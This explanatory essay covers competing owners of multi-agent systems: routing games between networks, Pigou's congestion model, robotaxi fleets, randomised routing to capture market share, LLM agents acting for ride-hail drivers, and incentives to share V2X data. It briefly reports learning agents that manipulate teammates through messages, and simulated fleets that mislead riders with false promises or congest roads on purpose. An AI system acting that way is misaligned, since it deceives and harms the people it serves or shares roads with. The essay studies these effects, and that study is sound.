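# Multi-agent systems with competing owners: incentives, shared information and dishonest signals

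## Operators, private goals and shared resources

A multi-agent system is a group of programs or machines that act in a shared environment, where each one's choices affect the others. Examples include internet routers that pass on each other's traffic, self-driving taxis in a city, and the delivery drones above it. Each router, taxi or drone is an agent, which means that it observes, decides and acts. An operator is the company or person that owns a group of agents and sets their goals.

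Many designs for multi-agent systems assume a single operator. In *Selfish Peering and Routing in the Internet*, Corbo and Petermann noted that much research on routing in data networks assumes a single owner who wants low delay or low cost across the whole network. The internet has many owners, and what suits one may not suit the others.

### A team with one owner

Researchers often model a cooperative team as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, which *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) sets out formally. At each step, the world is in some state s, and each agent sees only part of it and chooses an action based on what it has seen so far. The agents' combined actions, written a, move the world to a new state, and the team receives one number, the reward R(s, a). A solution gives each agent a policy, which is a rule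 that turns the agent's past observations into its next action. The best solution has the highest expected total reward.

The agents' cooperation depends on their sharing a single reward, R. Suppose the agents are one company's taxis and R falls with every second a passenger waits. A taxi that gives way at a junction delivers its own passenger a little later, but if the other taxis gain more time than it loses, R still rises and training reinforces giving way.

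Engineers usually train such a team together and then have the agents act separately, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the dominant approach to cooperative problems. During training, a component called a critic estimates how much reward will follow from a situation, and its estimates guide changes to each agent's policy. The critic may use the full state and every agent's action. Amato writes that training can draw on almost anything, including the policies of the other agents. After training, the engineers remove the critic, and each agent acts on its own observations. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025) names autonomous vehicles and multi-drone systems among the settings where the approach is particularly useful.

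Designers also assume, usually without needing to write it down, that the agents' messages are truthful. This follows from the shared reward. A message that misleads a teammate lowers the sender's own score, so training removes it. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) surveys experiments in which agents develop their own code, and in the representative ones the agents have "perfectly aligned incentives". In some designs, the messages are strings of continuous numbers, so the learning signal can flow back through the channel from receiver to sender. The agents then become, in effect, a single large neural network, and training corrects a misleading message like any other error.

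Cooperation is still hard. Amato notes that, in the worst case, the work of finding the best policies for such a team grows doubly exponentially with the size of the problem, because each agent must act without knowing what the others have seen. But this difficulty is computational, and no agent on the team has a motive to make it worse.

### What changes when the owners differ

When there are several operators, each has its own reward in place of the single R, and there is no longer a defined best solution. A plan that shortens waits for one company's passengers may lengthen them for another's, and nothing in the model determines which matters more. Adding up the rewards works only if the operators measure the same thing. In *Negotiation-Based Routing Between Neighboring ISPs*, Mahajan, Wetherall and Anderson (2005) describe two internet service providers, one trying to cut delay and the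 other trying to keep its cables from filling up. They argue that neither "optimal" nor "fair" has a defined meaning for this pair. Money could serve as a common measure in principle, but providers find it very hard to put a price on their internal considerations.

Operators also know things that their rivals do not. Agents on a cooperative team have partial views too, but for technical reasons that a designer can address, for example by fitting a radio to a car that cannot see round a corner. Competitors often withhold information deliberately. Mahajan and colleagues report that providers are reluctant to reveal their networks' layout and performance or the true cost of carrying traffic. A competitor with this information could add capacity along the most profitable routes.

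Joint training in its usual form becomes impossible, since it requires access to every agent's policy, or at least a simulator that all the owners trust with their software. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* notes that central training may be infeasible where privacy is critical. Amato writes that without central training, the agents have to learn during live interaction, with no prior coordination. *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Blumenkamp and Prorok, 2020) reports that agents that learn independently tend to perform poorly, because the others keep changing while they learn. A company can train its agents against imitations of its rivals' agents, but the imitations are guesses, and a rival's software update can suddenly make them inaccurate. If a rival's agent behaves badly, the company can adapt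 its own agents or complain, but it cannot retrain the rival's agent.

When a sender can profit from a receiver's mistake, training or commercial interest may favour misleading messages. The receiver then has little reason to trust cheap talk (messages that cost nothing to send, bind nobody and cannot be verified).

### Cables, streets and airspace

The internet consists of autonomous systems, each a network that one organisation runs with its own routing policy. Registries have allocated numbers for roughly 120,000 of them. Each operator owns or leases its routers and cables, and hardly any can reach the whole world without using someone else's. Capacity is scarce, especially on long-distance links. Some operators pay others to carry their traffic (transit). Others, often competitors of similar size, agree to exchange traffic for their own customers without payment (peering). Operators use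 the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) mainly to tell each other which destinations they can reach and through which other networks, and they keep their load, costs and internal layout private.

Robotaxi companies own their cars but share public roads. MATR's *Waymo and Zoox Expand Robotaxi Services Across U.S. Cities* (2026) puts the fleet of Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, at over 4,000 vehicles in 14 cities, while Amazon-backed Zoox is expanding in competition with it. In San Francisco the two share streets and customers, and Zoox is competing on price, according to TechSpot's *Zoox is taking on Waymo in San Francisco with free rides* (2026). Space is scarce on the road, at junctions and at the kerb. Cars already communicate in a limited way through indicators, brake lights and movement, and they could also exchange positions, intended routes and warnings by radio. Herger (2026), in *First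 Robotaxi Triell*, describes a video of a Zoox, a Waymo and a Tesla Cybercab in a three-way standoff, and suggests that cars trained to cope with erratic human drivers now meet other robotaxis that are erratic in a different way. The video shows three operators' agents in the same few metres of road, but it cannot establish the cause of the standoff.

Drones move in three dimensions and have no lanes. A delivery company, a surveying firm and a hobbyist may each own aircraft that need the same low-altitude air at the same time. None of them owns that air, and it runs short where flights converge, such as around depots and hospitals. Operators communicate mainly before take-off, by filing flight plans with unmanned aircraft system traffic management (UTM) services, known as U-space in Europe, which check the plans for conflicts. A plan's value to everyone else depends on whether the operator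 intends to fly it.

### A game with one packet each

A small game illustrates the basic problem in all three settings. Two networks, run by operators A and B, connect at several places. Each has one packet, a small unit of data, to deliver to a customer of the other. The sender can carry its packet a long way on its own cables and hand it over near the destination, or hand it over at once and leave the long haul to the other network. If both carry their packets the long way, each gets a payoff of 0. Handing a packet over at once raises the sender's payoff by 2 and lowers the other network's by 3.

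| | B carries further | B hands over at once |
|---|---|---|
| **A carries further** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −3, B: +2 |
| **A hands over at once** | A: +2, B: −3 | A: −1, B: −1 |

If B carries its packet further, A gets 0 by doing the same and 2 by handing its packet over. If B hands its packet over, A gets −3 by carrying its own further and −1 by handing it over. A therefore gains 2 by handing over whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Both hand over and get −1 each, although both would have got 0 by carrying their packets further.

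That outcome is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no participant can gain by changing only its own. If both operators were carrying further, either could raise its payoff from 0 to 2 by handing over instead. Once both hand over, an operator that alone goes back to carrying further drops from −1 to −3. An equilibrium is stable, but it can still be bad for everyone in it. Here both operators get −1, although each would get 0 if both carried further.

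The cost of 3 to the other network is an externality, meaning a cost or benefit of an operator's choice that falls on others. The sender counts its own saving of 2 but ignores the 3. An owner of both networks would count both, so it would carry the packet further.

The same table also describes a public good, which benefits everyone in a group, including those who contributed nothing to it. Suppose that carrying a packet further uses cable capacity worth 5 to the sender, and that the smoother service is worth 3 to each operator, since both have customers on the line. Each operator starts at −1, the table's payoff when neither makes the effort. If only A makes it, A loses 5 and gains 3, which takes it to −3, while B gains 3 and rises to +2. If both make it, each loses 5 and gains 6, which takes them to 0. These payoffs match the table's. Each operator's effort is worth 6 to the pair, more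 than the 5 it uses up, but the operator who makes it receives only 3.

Larger groups can do worse. *A Whirlwind Tour of Game Theory*, a set of lecture slides from George Mason University, describes a game in which each of n countries can control its pollution at a cost of 3. If every country that pollutes adds a cost of 1 to all countries, including itself, then polluting saves a country 2, whatever the others do. With ten countries, all of them pollute and each bears a cost of 10, when each would have borne only 3 if they had all controlled their pollution.

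### Hot potatoes on real cables

Networks commonly hand traffic over at the nearest exit, a practice engineers call hot-potato routing. Bhatia (2026), in *Airtel-Tata Comm routing is cold potato in India?*, traced the path from a router of the carrier Arelion in Frankfurt to a machine of the carrier Cogent in San Francisco. Cogent's equipment appeared at the second step, about a millisecond away, and Cogent carried the packet across the Atlantic. In the other direction, Cogent handed the packet to Arelion in the San Francisco Bay Area, and Arelion carried it the rest of the way.

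Companies write the practice into their terms. Verizon's *Interconnection Policy for Internet Networks* requires both sides of an unpaid connection to use "shortest exit routing" unless they agree otherwise, and it limits the imbalance in traffic between them to 1.8 to 1. Neither side may therefore send more than about 64% of the traffic, though the limit does not prevent long detours. Corbo and Petermann say shortest exit routing is popular because it is easy to enforce and simple, since a router needs only local knowledge to follow it.

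Hot-potato routing wastes less than the game might suggest, at least in distance. Mahajan and colleagues cite a theoretical result that it can be up to three times as bad as the best routing, under certain assumptions about the layout of the networks. They then simulated pairs of providers using more than sixty measured network maps. The average loss in distance was small, and most of the possible gain came from a small fraction of roundabout paths. Coordination helped much more with overload, often cutting the risk considerably. The maps are two decades old, so the sizes of these effects may have changed.

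Not all rivals use hot-potato routing. Bhatia found that in India, Airtel and Tata Communications each carry traffic over long distances and hand it over near its destination. For example, a packet from Bangalore to an Airtel server near Delhi stayed on Tata's network until the Delhi region. Bhatia guesses that this is a habit from an older exchange, where operators announced only regional routes, and that the operators have not yet coordinated to change it. The Indian case does not refute the game, but the payoff table alone is not enough to predict behaviour, because it leaves out habit, contracts and which destinations a company can reach through which connection. Carrying traffic further is not necessarily better, either. In an example from Mahajan and colleagues, the best handover point for both networks is in the middle, and always handing over late wastes as much as always handing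 over early.

### Self-interest without malice

Both operators in the game are self-interested, meaning that each pursues its own payoff without regard to the payoffs of others. A malicious operator, by contrast, counts the other's loss as a gain. The two types can look identical from outside, since both hand over the packet, but a change in prices can distinguish them. If the sender is charged 3 for every early handover, a self-interested operator stops, because it would be paying 3 to save 2. A malicious operator may well pay the charge and continue.

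Blumenkamp and Prorok found that an agent that pursued only its own reward learned to manipulate its teammates through their communication channel. They stress that such agents need not be adversarial by design and are "simply programmed to disregard other agents' rewards".

A system can also fail when its operators are not in conflict over the result. Mahajan and colleagues describe two networks joined by three links. When the middle link breaks, the sending network shifts the stranded traffic to the bottom link, which overloads the receiving network. The receiver then steers some of that traffic to the top link, which overloads the sender, so the sender moves it back to the bottom. Each step is a reasonable response to what one operator can see, and the cycle can go on indefinitely. An incident of this kind between two large providers lasted two days, until their staff coordinated by hand.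 Both companies wanted it to end, and an arrangement that suited both existed, but neither could see into the other's network.

Information was enough there because neither side gained from the oscillation. In the hot-potato game, each operator will still hand over its packet even if both know every number in the table, unless something makes each operator's restraint depend on the other's.

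## Competing fleets on the same roads

A car that joins a busy road delays everyone else on it, including other cars of its own company, whereas a packet that a network hands over early burdens one other network. A company with many cars on the road bears more of the delay it causes than a company with few, so the outcome depends on the number and size of the companies.

### Pigou's two roads

The economist Arthur Pigou described the standard example in 1920. Two roads lead from one town to another. The first is long but never fills up, and a trip on it always takes one hour. The second is short and narrow, and a trip on it takes x hours, where x is the share of all traffic that uses it. If 30% of the cars take the second road, each of them needs 0.3 hours.

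A share x of the cars then pays x each and the remaining 1 − x pay 1 each, so the average cost is

x² + (1 − x).

The average travel time is lowest at x = 1/2. Half the cars then need an hour, the other half need half an hour, and the average is 3/4 of an hour.

Drivers who choose for themselves do not stay at that split. Anyone on the first road has a travel time of 1 and could cut it to about 1/2 by switching, and switching saves time as long as x is below 1. In equilibrium everyone is on the second road with a travel time of 1, which is no better than if that road did not exist. The price of anarchy is the total cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. Cost here is travel time, so the ratio is 1 divided by 3/4, or 4/3.

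The gap comes from an externality. Each car added to the second road spends time x on its own trip and slightly delays every car already there, by a total of another x. It therefore adds 2x to total travel time, which equals the first road's travel time of 1 when x = 1/2. Drivers consider only their own x, so cars keep joining the second road until x = 1.

### From one fleet to many

Now let N companies run 1/N of the cars each, and let each company route its own cars to minimise their total travel time. Write y for the traffic that one company puts on the second road and z for what the others put there. The second road costs y + z, and the company's total is

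y(y + z) + (1/N − y).

Moving a little more traffic to the second road changes this total at the rate 2y + z − 1. The company stops when the rate is zero, so 2y + z = 1. Since x = y + z, this is the same as y = 1 − x. All N companies are in the same position, so x = Ny = N(1 − x), which gives

x = N/(N + 1).

With this share on the second road, the average cost is 1 − N/(N + 1)².

| Equal companies | Share on the second road | Average cost | Ratio to the best possible |
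|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 1.04 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 1.12 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 1.22 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

When a company adds a car to the second road, it counts that car's travel time, x, plus the delay to its other cars there, y. If one company owns all the cars, y equals x and it counts the full 2x. If four companies each own a quarter of the cars on the road, each ignores three quarters of the delay it causes. A company with only a few cars behaves almost like a lone driver.

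Real companies differ in size, and the small ones have an advantage. *Fighting for Routes* (2023) analyses routing companies that each serve only their own customers, such as rival taxi firms or navigation apps. Suppose one company has 10% of the cars and its only rival has 90%. The small company does best by sending every car down the second road. Its rival then sends half of its cars there, which brings the travel time on that road to 0.55. The small company's customers all travel in 0.55, while the large company's customers average 0.775 because it keeps half of them on the slow road.

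If customers can choose their company, they will leave the large one for the small one because it offers quicker trips. *Fighting for Routes* shows that this continues until the companies are equal in size, which is also when total travel time is highest. In the example, the average travel time rises from 0.753 to 0.778.

These losses are modest because delay on Pigou's second road grows in direct proportion to traffic. Traffic engineers commonly use a steeper curve, in which delay grows with the fourth power of traffic. If the delay on the second road is x⁴ instead of x, the formula in *Fighting for Routes* gives a price of anarchy of 1.06 for two equal companies, 1.25 for four and 2.15 for drivers who each choose alone. It is safer to read these figures as results for Pigou's network, because the paper's claim that its formula is a worst case for any road layout relies on a theorem about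 drivers who each choose alone.

The paper also tested one, two or three learning agents that routed traffic on a network with four routes, playing 100 rounds at a time. Their total costs settled close to the predicted equilibrium.

### Restraint backed by a threat

The derivation covers a single day, but commuters make the same trips every day, so a company can decide whether to hold back today based on what the others did yesterday. *When Competition Helps* (Geffner, Karpas and Tennenholtz, 2025) studies Pigou's network as a repeated game and finds that several competing companies can sustain the best split but a dominant company cannot, which looks like the opposite of what the table above shows.

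The difference is that a car in the derivation goes wherever its company sends it, while Geffner and colleagues let riders override the route. A sole company would like to split its cars evenly between the two roads, but a rider whose car is heading for the slow road can save half an hour by switching to the fast one. The company therefore needs some way to remove the incentive to switch.

Geffner and colleagues look for a set of strategies with four properties:

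- Individual rationality: no group of riders can lower its long-run travel time by overriding the recommended routes.
- Resilience to competition: no company can lower its customers' long-run travel time by routing them differently, given what the other companies do.
- Optimality: whatever has happened in the past, traffic returns to the best split.
- No collective punishments: on no day does a company choose a routing when another routing of its own cars would have left every company better off, itself included.

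The last property excludes a kind of threat that works in theory but is hard to believe in practice. All companies could agree to flood the second road for five days after any deviation, and to do the same to any company that refuses to take part. Each would then hurt its own customers only because it feared the others. With two companies this becomes absurd, because A must punish B to keep B from punishing A for not punishing B.

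The proposed strategy is milder. Every company starts with an even split and rotates its cars, so that each rider gets the fast road every other day and has an average travel time of 3/4. If too much traffic appears on the second road, all companies switch to the one-day equilibrium, in which each does what is best for its own customers that day. They return to the even split after a fixed number of days, and further deviations lengthen this period.

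With four equal companies, the travel time on the second road is 0.8 during the punishment. A rider who overrides the route on a slow-road day travels for 1/2 instead of 1, an immediate gain of 1/2. During the punishment, even a rider who always takes the second road travels for 0.8 a day, 0.05 more than the usual average of 0.75. Cancelling the gain takes more than ten such days, and the paper's formula sets the punishment at twelve days. Companies are easier to deter than riders. A company that sends all its cars down the second road while the other three keep to the even split cuts its average travel time from 0.75 to 0.625, and two days of punishment at an average of 0.84 cancel that gain.

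The arithmetic also shows why 3/4 is the threshold. Let F be the share of traffic on the second road in the one-day equilibrium. If F is above 3/4, the punishment delays a disobedient rider more than obedience would have, and strategies with all four properties exist. If F is below 3/4, a rider can take the second road every day, including during punishments, and still have a travel time below 3/4. The companies could deter such riders only by pushing the second road's share of traffic above F, which the fourth property forbids because at least one company would then be slowing everyone, including its own customers, without benefit.

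For N equal companies, F is N/(N + 1). With two companies, F is 2/3, which is too low, and with four it is 4/5, which is high enough. With three, F is exactly 3/4, the borderline value, which is enough here because no company's one-day equilibrium puts all of its cars on the second road. For unequal companies, Geffner and colleagues prove that the four properties can be achieved if each company controls less than a quarter of the traffic, and cannot be if any company controls more than half.

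A sole company fails because its only threat is to congest the second road, which would slow only its own cars. Competitors can punish by routing selfishly, and each is willing to do so because that is its best choice that day. This threat holds the agreement together in the repeated game, even though selfish routing made competition harmful in the one-day game.

How much this matters depends on whether riders can override the route they are given. Owners of automated cars and users of navigation apps can, but robotaxi passengers usually cannot. A sole robotaxi company that ignored route requests could therefore impose the best split of traffic without any threat, at least until its passengers found another way to travel.

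### Human drivers, noisy traffic and impatient companies

Geffner and colleagues assume that every car is automated. They argue that human traffic can be treated as a fixed feature of the road because human drivers choose first and always use the same routes. But people who notice that the second road stays fast will move to it. Suppose a fifth of the traffic is human drivers who always take that road. The companies can still keep half of all traffic on it by sending fewer of their own cars there, and the overall average travel time remains 0.75. But their riders' average is now 0.81, while the human drivers' is 0.5, so riders have a good reason to cancel their subscriptions and drive. Once these human drivers make up more than half of the traffic, the companies can no longer achieve the best split.

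The strategy also requires everyone to see how much traffic took each road. Roadside counters can measure this, and the companies don't need to know whose cars caused an excess, since the punishment falls on everyone. But demand in the model never changes, whereas on real roads a football match or a closed lane can produce the same excess as a deviation. Companies that punished every excess would often do so when no one had deviated, but tolerating small excesses would let a rival cheat by small amounts.

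Geffner and colleagues describe a variant for cases where it is known who deviated. Disobedient riders can make amends by taking the slow road for several days, and the loss to everyone else can be made as small as one likes. Jamróz and Kucharski (2025), in *Detection of coordinated fleet vehicles in route choice urban games. Part I*, study whether a city with one coordinated fleet among human drivers can work out which roads the fleet's cars took, given the fleet's size, its objective and the total traffic on each road. They prove that the city can do so if the fleet gives its own travel time more weight than other people's, but not if the fleet minimises everyone's total time, because many different mixtures of fleet cars and human drivers then add up to the same best split. The method therefore works for the fleets a city would most want to detect, provided the company has told the truth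 about its size and objective.

Patience is the most delicate assumption. The gain from deviating is immediate and the punishment comes later, so riders and companies must care almost as much about next week as about today. A visitor who will be in the city for one day has nothing to lose, and a company about to run out of money has little. Punishments also accumulate. For any fixed degree of patience, some history of deviations leaves so many punishment days outstanding that the threat of one more would not deter anyone. Geffner and colleagues accept this, and require only that for each history some degree of patience would be enough.

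The thresholds of a quarter and a half apply to Pigou's network. The paper conjectures, but does not prove, that similar thresholds exist for other networks. Even where a good equilibrium exists, companies may not reach it, because repeating the selfish one-day equilibrium forever is also stable. The learning agents in *Fighting for Routes* had 100 rounds in which to discover that restraint could benefit them, and they settled near the selfish outcome. That experiment had at most three agents and used a different network, so it was not much of a test of the strategy in *When Competition Helps*, but it does suggest that ordinary trial-and-error learning will not find such a strategy unaided.

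### Who loses when people share the road

Most cities will have human drivers and automated fleets on the same streets for years. Jamróz, Akman and colleagues (2025) simulated this mixture in *Social implications of coexistence of CAVs and human drivers*, where CAVs are connected and autonomous vehicles. Every day, 1,000 drivers chose between two routes, learning only from their own trips. After 200 days, the researchers replaced some drivers with a centrally coordinated fleet that knew all travel times and could predict the human drivers' choices. They let traffic settle for another 100 days, then compared travel times with those before the change.

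A small fleet that minimised its own travel time shortened its own trips but made human drivers' trips longer. A large fleet with the same aim shortened both groups' trips, and the human drivers gained more than the fleet did. This matches the prediction from Pigou's network, because a large fleet bears much of the congestion it causes. Travel times also became less equal, because a better overall split requires some cars to take the slow route.

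The researchers also tried a malicious fleet, which aimed to make human drivers' trips as long as possible. A small malicious fleet resembled the selfish one, but a large one could set off oscillations that slowed everyone, including its own cars. When drivers were free to switch between driving themselves and joining the fleet, however, the malicious strategy could gain a larger share of the market. A company that cares only about how many customers it has may therefore act the same way as one that wants to harm human drivers.

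Automated cars can also coordinate without a company directing them. *Equilibria in routing games with connected autonomous vehicles may not be strong* (2025) shows that self-interested automated cars may form clubs that choose routes together. Even at a Nash equilibrium, where no car gains by switching routes alone, several cars that switch at the same moment may all gain. The effect appeared at different shares of automated cars, with different traffic-signal settings, and when human drivers adapted.

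Each automated car can also choose routes for its own benefit, the opposite extreme from a single fleet. *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (Psarou, Rams and colleagues, 2026) simulates this case on the street maps of Ingolstadt in Germany, with 1,035 vehicles, and Provins in France, with 523. Simulated human drivers first spent 300 days choosing among four routes each. The researchers then replaced some of them with automated cars, each of which learned separately over 10,000 simulated days. They measured travel times over the next 100 days.

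In Ingolstadt, with 40% of the cars automated and selfish, the automated cars' travel times fell by 3.7% and human drivers' rose by 1.7%. Traffic as a whole became 0.5% faster. Each human driver's loss is small, perhaps 20 seconds on a 20-minute trip, but the losses fall consistently on people who did not buy the new technology.

Psarou and colleagues then added a social term to each car's reward. They reran each day's traffic without that car, added up the time everyone else would have saved, and subtracted a tenth of this sum from the car's reward. The sum is the externality from Pigou's network, measured by simulation. With the social term, human drivers' travel times rose by 1.1% instead of 1.7%, and the overall improvement grew from 0.5% to 0.9%. The automated cars gained 3.8% instead of 3.7%, a difference far smaller than the variation between runs.

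Increasing the weight on the social term helped little. Doubling it to a fifth reduced the harm to human drivers by another 0.1 percentage points but left the automated cars 1.3 points worse off. In Pigou's network, full weight would produce the best split of traffic. In Ingolstadt, however, a weight of one half already made traffic slower overall, perhaps because a sum over a thousand other trips is a noisy signal to learn from.

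If only some cars carry the social term, they do worse than the rest. When the researchers gave it to a random tenth of the automated cars, those cars' travel times fell by 3.5%, while the selfish ones' fell by 3.8%. When they gave it to the tenth whose route choices affected traffic most, those cars became 0.2% slower than before automation, while the selfish ones became 4.2% faster. Part of the second gap may reflect which cars the researchers picked, but the selfish cars did better in both cases. If only one company adopted the social term, it would give its customers slower trips than its rivals do, to benefit people who are not its customers. It would be like the network in the packet game that carries its traffic further while the other hands over at once.

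### Congestion as a sales method

So far the companies have wanted short trips for their customers, but a company that wants as many customers as possible may route its cars very differently. *Market share maximizing strategies of CAV fleet operators may cause chaos* (Jamróz, Kucharski and Watling, 2025) gives an example with two identical roads. A trip on either road takes 1 + q, where q is the share of traffic on that road. Ninety percent of drivers like automated driving, and an hour of it feels like 0.7 hours to them because they can read or work. The other 10 percent dislike it, so an hour feels like 1.3 hours.

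The best routing is an even split, with a travel time of 1.5 for everyone. With this split, the reluctant drivers will never join the fleet, because 1.5 in an automated car feels like 1.95 to them, and they can drive themselves in 1.5. No fixed routing will change this, because even if the company always gave them the faster road, they could take that road in their own cars.

The company can win over the reluctant drivers by choosing a road at random each morning, sending 90% of the traffic down it and the remaining 10% down the other. The trip takes 1.9 on the crowded road and 1.1 on the quieter one. The company always sends the reluctant drivers down the quieter road, which feels like 1.3 × 1.1 = 1.43 to them, and the enthusiasts down the crowded one, which feels like 0.7 × 1.9 = 1.33. Anyone who leaves the fleet has to guess which road is quieter and faces an average of 1.5, so nobody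 leaves and the company has the whole market.

The actual average travel time has risen by 21%, from 1.5 to 1.82. The whole increase falls on the enthusiasts, whose trips take 1.9 instead of 1.5. They stay because leaving would feel worse. The company creates the congestion and sells the reluctant drivers a way to avoid it.

The trick works only if the coin toss stays secret until people have chosen a road. A driver with live traffic information could take the empty road, so the example fits badly with cities where navigation apps show congestion within minutes. It would fit better where the jam forms after most drivers have set out.

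In *Randomized routing strategies of fleets of CAVs may prove market efficient*, Jamróz, Gorczyca and Kucharski (2026) simulated two competing companies over 300 days, with 200 drivers and two identical roads. Each company promised each driver an average travel time. Drivers chose to join one of the fleets or drive themselves, based on these promises, their own tastes and how well the companies had kept past promises. The city paid the companies by number of users.

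A company without a rival won more customers with randomised routing than with routing that aimed at the best split. With two companies, neither form of randomised routing clearly beat the other. But a company that kept to plain routing lost customers to a rival that randomised, so it had a reason to randomise too. Average travel times rose and varied widely from day to day for both fleet customers and independent drivers.

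The companies also did better by promising travel times that they could not deliver. In some runs, the promised times were half the best achievable average. This advantage faded with plain routing, as drivers compared the promises with their experience, but lasted with randomised routing.

Jamróz and colleagues propose that the city pay companies partly for market share and partly for the average travel time of all traffic. When the two parts had about equal weight, plain routing became competitive again, because a company that caused congestion lost income. This requires the city to pay the companies, but robotaxi companies now earn their money from fares, so a city would need some other means, such as licence fees, to get the same effect. The model also assumes that the companies know every driver's tastes perfectly, which makes it easier for them to decide whom to send down which road.

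### Self-interested drivers in Manhattan

In ride-hailing, drivers often own their cars, so each is in effect an operator with one vehicle. Software may soon make decisions for them. A European Union directive that member states must put into national law by December 2026 requires platforms to explain in plain language how their algorithms manage workers. In *When Disclosure Is Compulsory*, Wang and Fielbaum (2026) studied what happens when drivers give such an explanation to a language model and tell it to maximise their net income.

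The simulation covered a day in Manhattan with 500 drivers and about 52,000 ride requests, drawn from taxi records of March 2016. The agents could refuse passengers, decline paid offers to move to another zone, and move on their own without pay. For comparison, compliant drivers accepted every passenger and offer, and moved only when the platform told them to.

The platform used one of two policies for moving idle drivers. Under the reactive policy, it counted the requests it had just failed to serve in each zone and paid drivers to go there. Under the anticipatory policy, it forecast demand and offered drivers payment to move only where it expected the extra commission to exceed the payment. With compliant drivers, both policies earned the platform about $136,500 a day. Under the reactive policy, the platform made two and a half times as many offers as under the anticipatory policy, served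 58% of requests rather than 51%, and left drivers with $592 a day rather than $520.

When all 500 drivers used the agent, the anticipatory policy raised drivers' income, the platform's profit and the share of requests served by 10–12% each compared with full compliance. The reactive policy raised the platform's profit by 4–8%, but drivers earned at most $3 a day more.

The contrast was sharper in mixed fleets, in which 100 or 250 drivers used the agent and the others complied. Under the anticipatory policy, agent users gained $71–90 a day each and compliant drivers gained $2–10. Under the reactive policy, agent users gained $6–21, while compliant drivers lost $2.70–6.50. Each compliant driver's loss was about 1% of a day's income, but their total losses roughly equaled the agent users' total gains.

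The location of the idle drivers explains this result. The anticipatory policy made few offers, so many compliant drivers sat in quiet zones. In the last hour of the day, about 40% of them were in waits of more than half an hour. An agent that left a quiet zone for a busy one usually picked up a passenger whom nobody would otherwise have served, and each such move added 0.8 to 1.4 trips to the market's total. The reactive policy had already sent plenty of drivers to the busy zones, so an agent that moved there usually took a fare that a compliant driver would have had, and each move added only 0.1 to 0.3 trips.

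So the same self-interested behaviour created new income under the anticipatory policy and shifted existing income under the reactive one. But the gains under the anticipatory policy started from a low base. Even when all 500 drivers used the agent, they earned 3–4% more under the reactive policy, which also served slightly more passengers. The gains under the anticipatory policy also shrank as more drivers used the agent, from nearly $90 a day per user with 100 users to a little over $50 with all 500. The simulation also fixed passengers' requests in advance, so passengers could not respond to higher fares by walking instead.

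Explaining the rules also made agents more likely to accept the platform's paid offers. Under the reactive policy, agents accepted 22% of offers without an explanation, and many of those who declined drove to the same zones unpaid. With the explanation they accepted 75%, and the platform's profit fell by 3.7% because it was now paying for moves it had been getting for nothing. Under the anticipatory policy, acceptance rose just as steeply but profit hardly changed, since that policy made offers only for moves predicted to pay for themselves.

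## What shared information is worth, and why companies hold it back

The companies in the repeated routing game needed to know only how much traffic each road had carried. Real fleets also collect information that could help a rival's car avoid a crash, such as the position of a stopped lorry around a bend, but they share little of it.

### Warnings, crash records and intentions

Vehicle-to-everything communication (V2X) lets cars exchange radio messages with each other and with traffic signals and other road equipment. According to LAist's *U.S. presses the reset button on technology that lets cars talk*, the messages continuously report speed, position and road conditions, even around corners and in dense fog. Suppose fog cuts visibility to 50 metres. A car travelling at 100 km/h covers that distance in 1.8 seconds, too little time to stop for a stationary lorry. A warning sent when the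 lorry is 300 metres away gives the car almost eleven seconds.

Companies could also pool their records of rare crashes and near-crashes. Suppose five companies each drive 10 million miles a year, and a dangerous situation arises once every 10 million miles on average. In any one year, each company has a 37% chance of not encountering it. The chance that none of the five encounters it is below 1%, so if they pooled their records, all five could almost certainly prepare for it.

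Cars could also share their intentions. The three robotaxis in the standoff Herger described might have cleared the junction sooner if each had announced which way it planned to go and the others had trusted the announcements.

In 2014, US regulators projected that warnings between vehicles at junctions and during left turns could prevent up to 592,000 crashes and save 1,083 lives a year once every vehicle had the equipment. A speaker from the National Operations Center of Excellence, a partnership of US transport bodies, told AASHTO Journal that measuring the benefits of vehicle-to-everything (V2X) communication requires many equipped vehicles.

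Such vehicles may stay scarce for years. Microwave Journal's *The Challenges and Opportunities with Implementing V2X* gives an older forecast that, without a legal mandate, only 16% of vehicles built in North America in 2030 would have V2X. Two cars can warn each other only if both have it. If 16% of all cars on the road had it and cars met at random, both would have it in fewer than 3% of encounters, so an early buyer gets little for the money. The US Department of Transportation's briefing *Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Technology* points out that the equipment also has to work across brands.

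In 2026, the federal government was still paying for trials. USDOT's *V2X Accelerator Reaches Critical Milestone* describes a $60 million programme with sites in Texas, Utah and Arizona, each of which must demonstrate a working system to receive money for the next phase. Texas and Utah held their demonstrations in July and August, and Arizona planned one for later in the year. In Texas, rain at times almost hid the traffic signals from drivers, but the system still sent the cars the signals' status. The industry association 5GAA has its own showcases. Its *C-V2X Technology Reaches U.S. Milestone with the First "Day One Deployment District"* announced one in Atlanta in 2025, and its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) includes demonstrations in Paris traffic the same year.

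Several of the functions demonstrated in Texas and Utah, such as red-light warnings and priority for emergency vehicles, depend on traffic signals. A road authority can share the state of its signals freely because it has no competitors, while fleets that compete for passengers have more reason to hesitate before sharing information.

### When sharing pays the group but not the sender

Suppose that sharing a piece of information costs the sender c and brings a benefit b to each of n operators, including the sender. The cost may be an engineer's time spent preparing a crash recording. The sender benefits too, because its cars share the streets with the cars that become safer. Sharing is worthwhile for the group if

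nb > c,

but for the sender only if

b > c.

With n = 5, b = 2 and c = 4, one shared recording brings the group 10 and costs the sender 4, for a net gain of 6. The sender loses 2 (2 − 4 = −2), while each of the other four companies gains 2.

If all five companies share a recording, each gets 5 × 2 − 4 = 6. But if one company stops sharing, it saves 4 and loses only 2, so its payoff rises to 8 while the others' payoffs fall to 4. Sharing lowers a company's own payoff by 2 however many others share, so in the only Nash equilibrium nobody shares and everyone gets 0.

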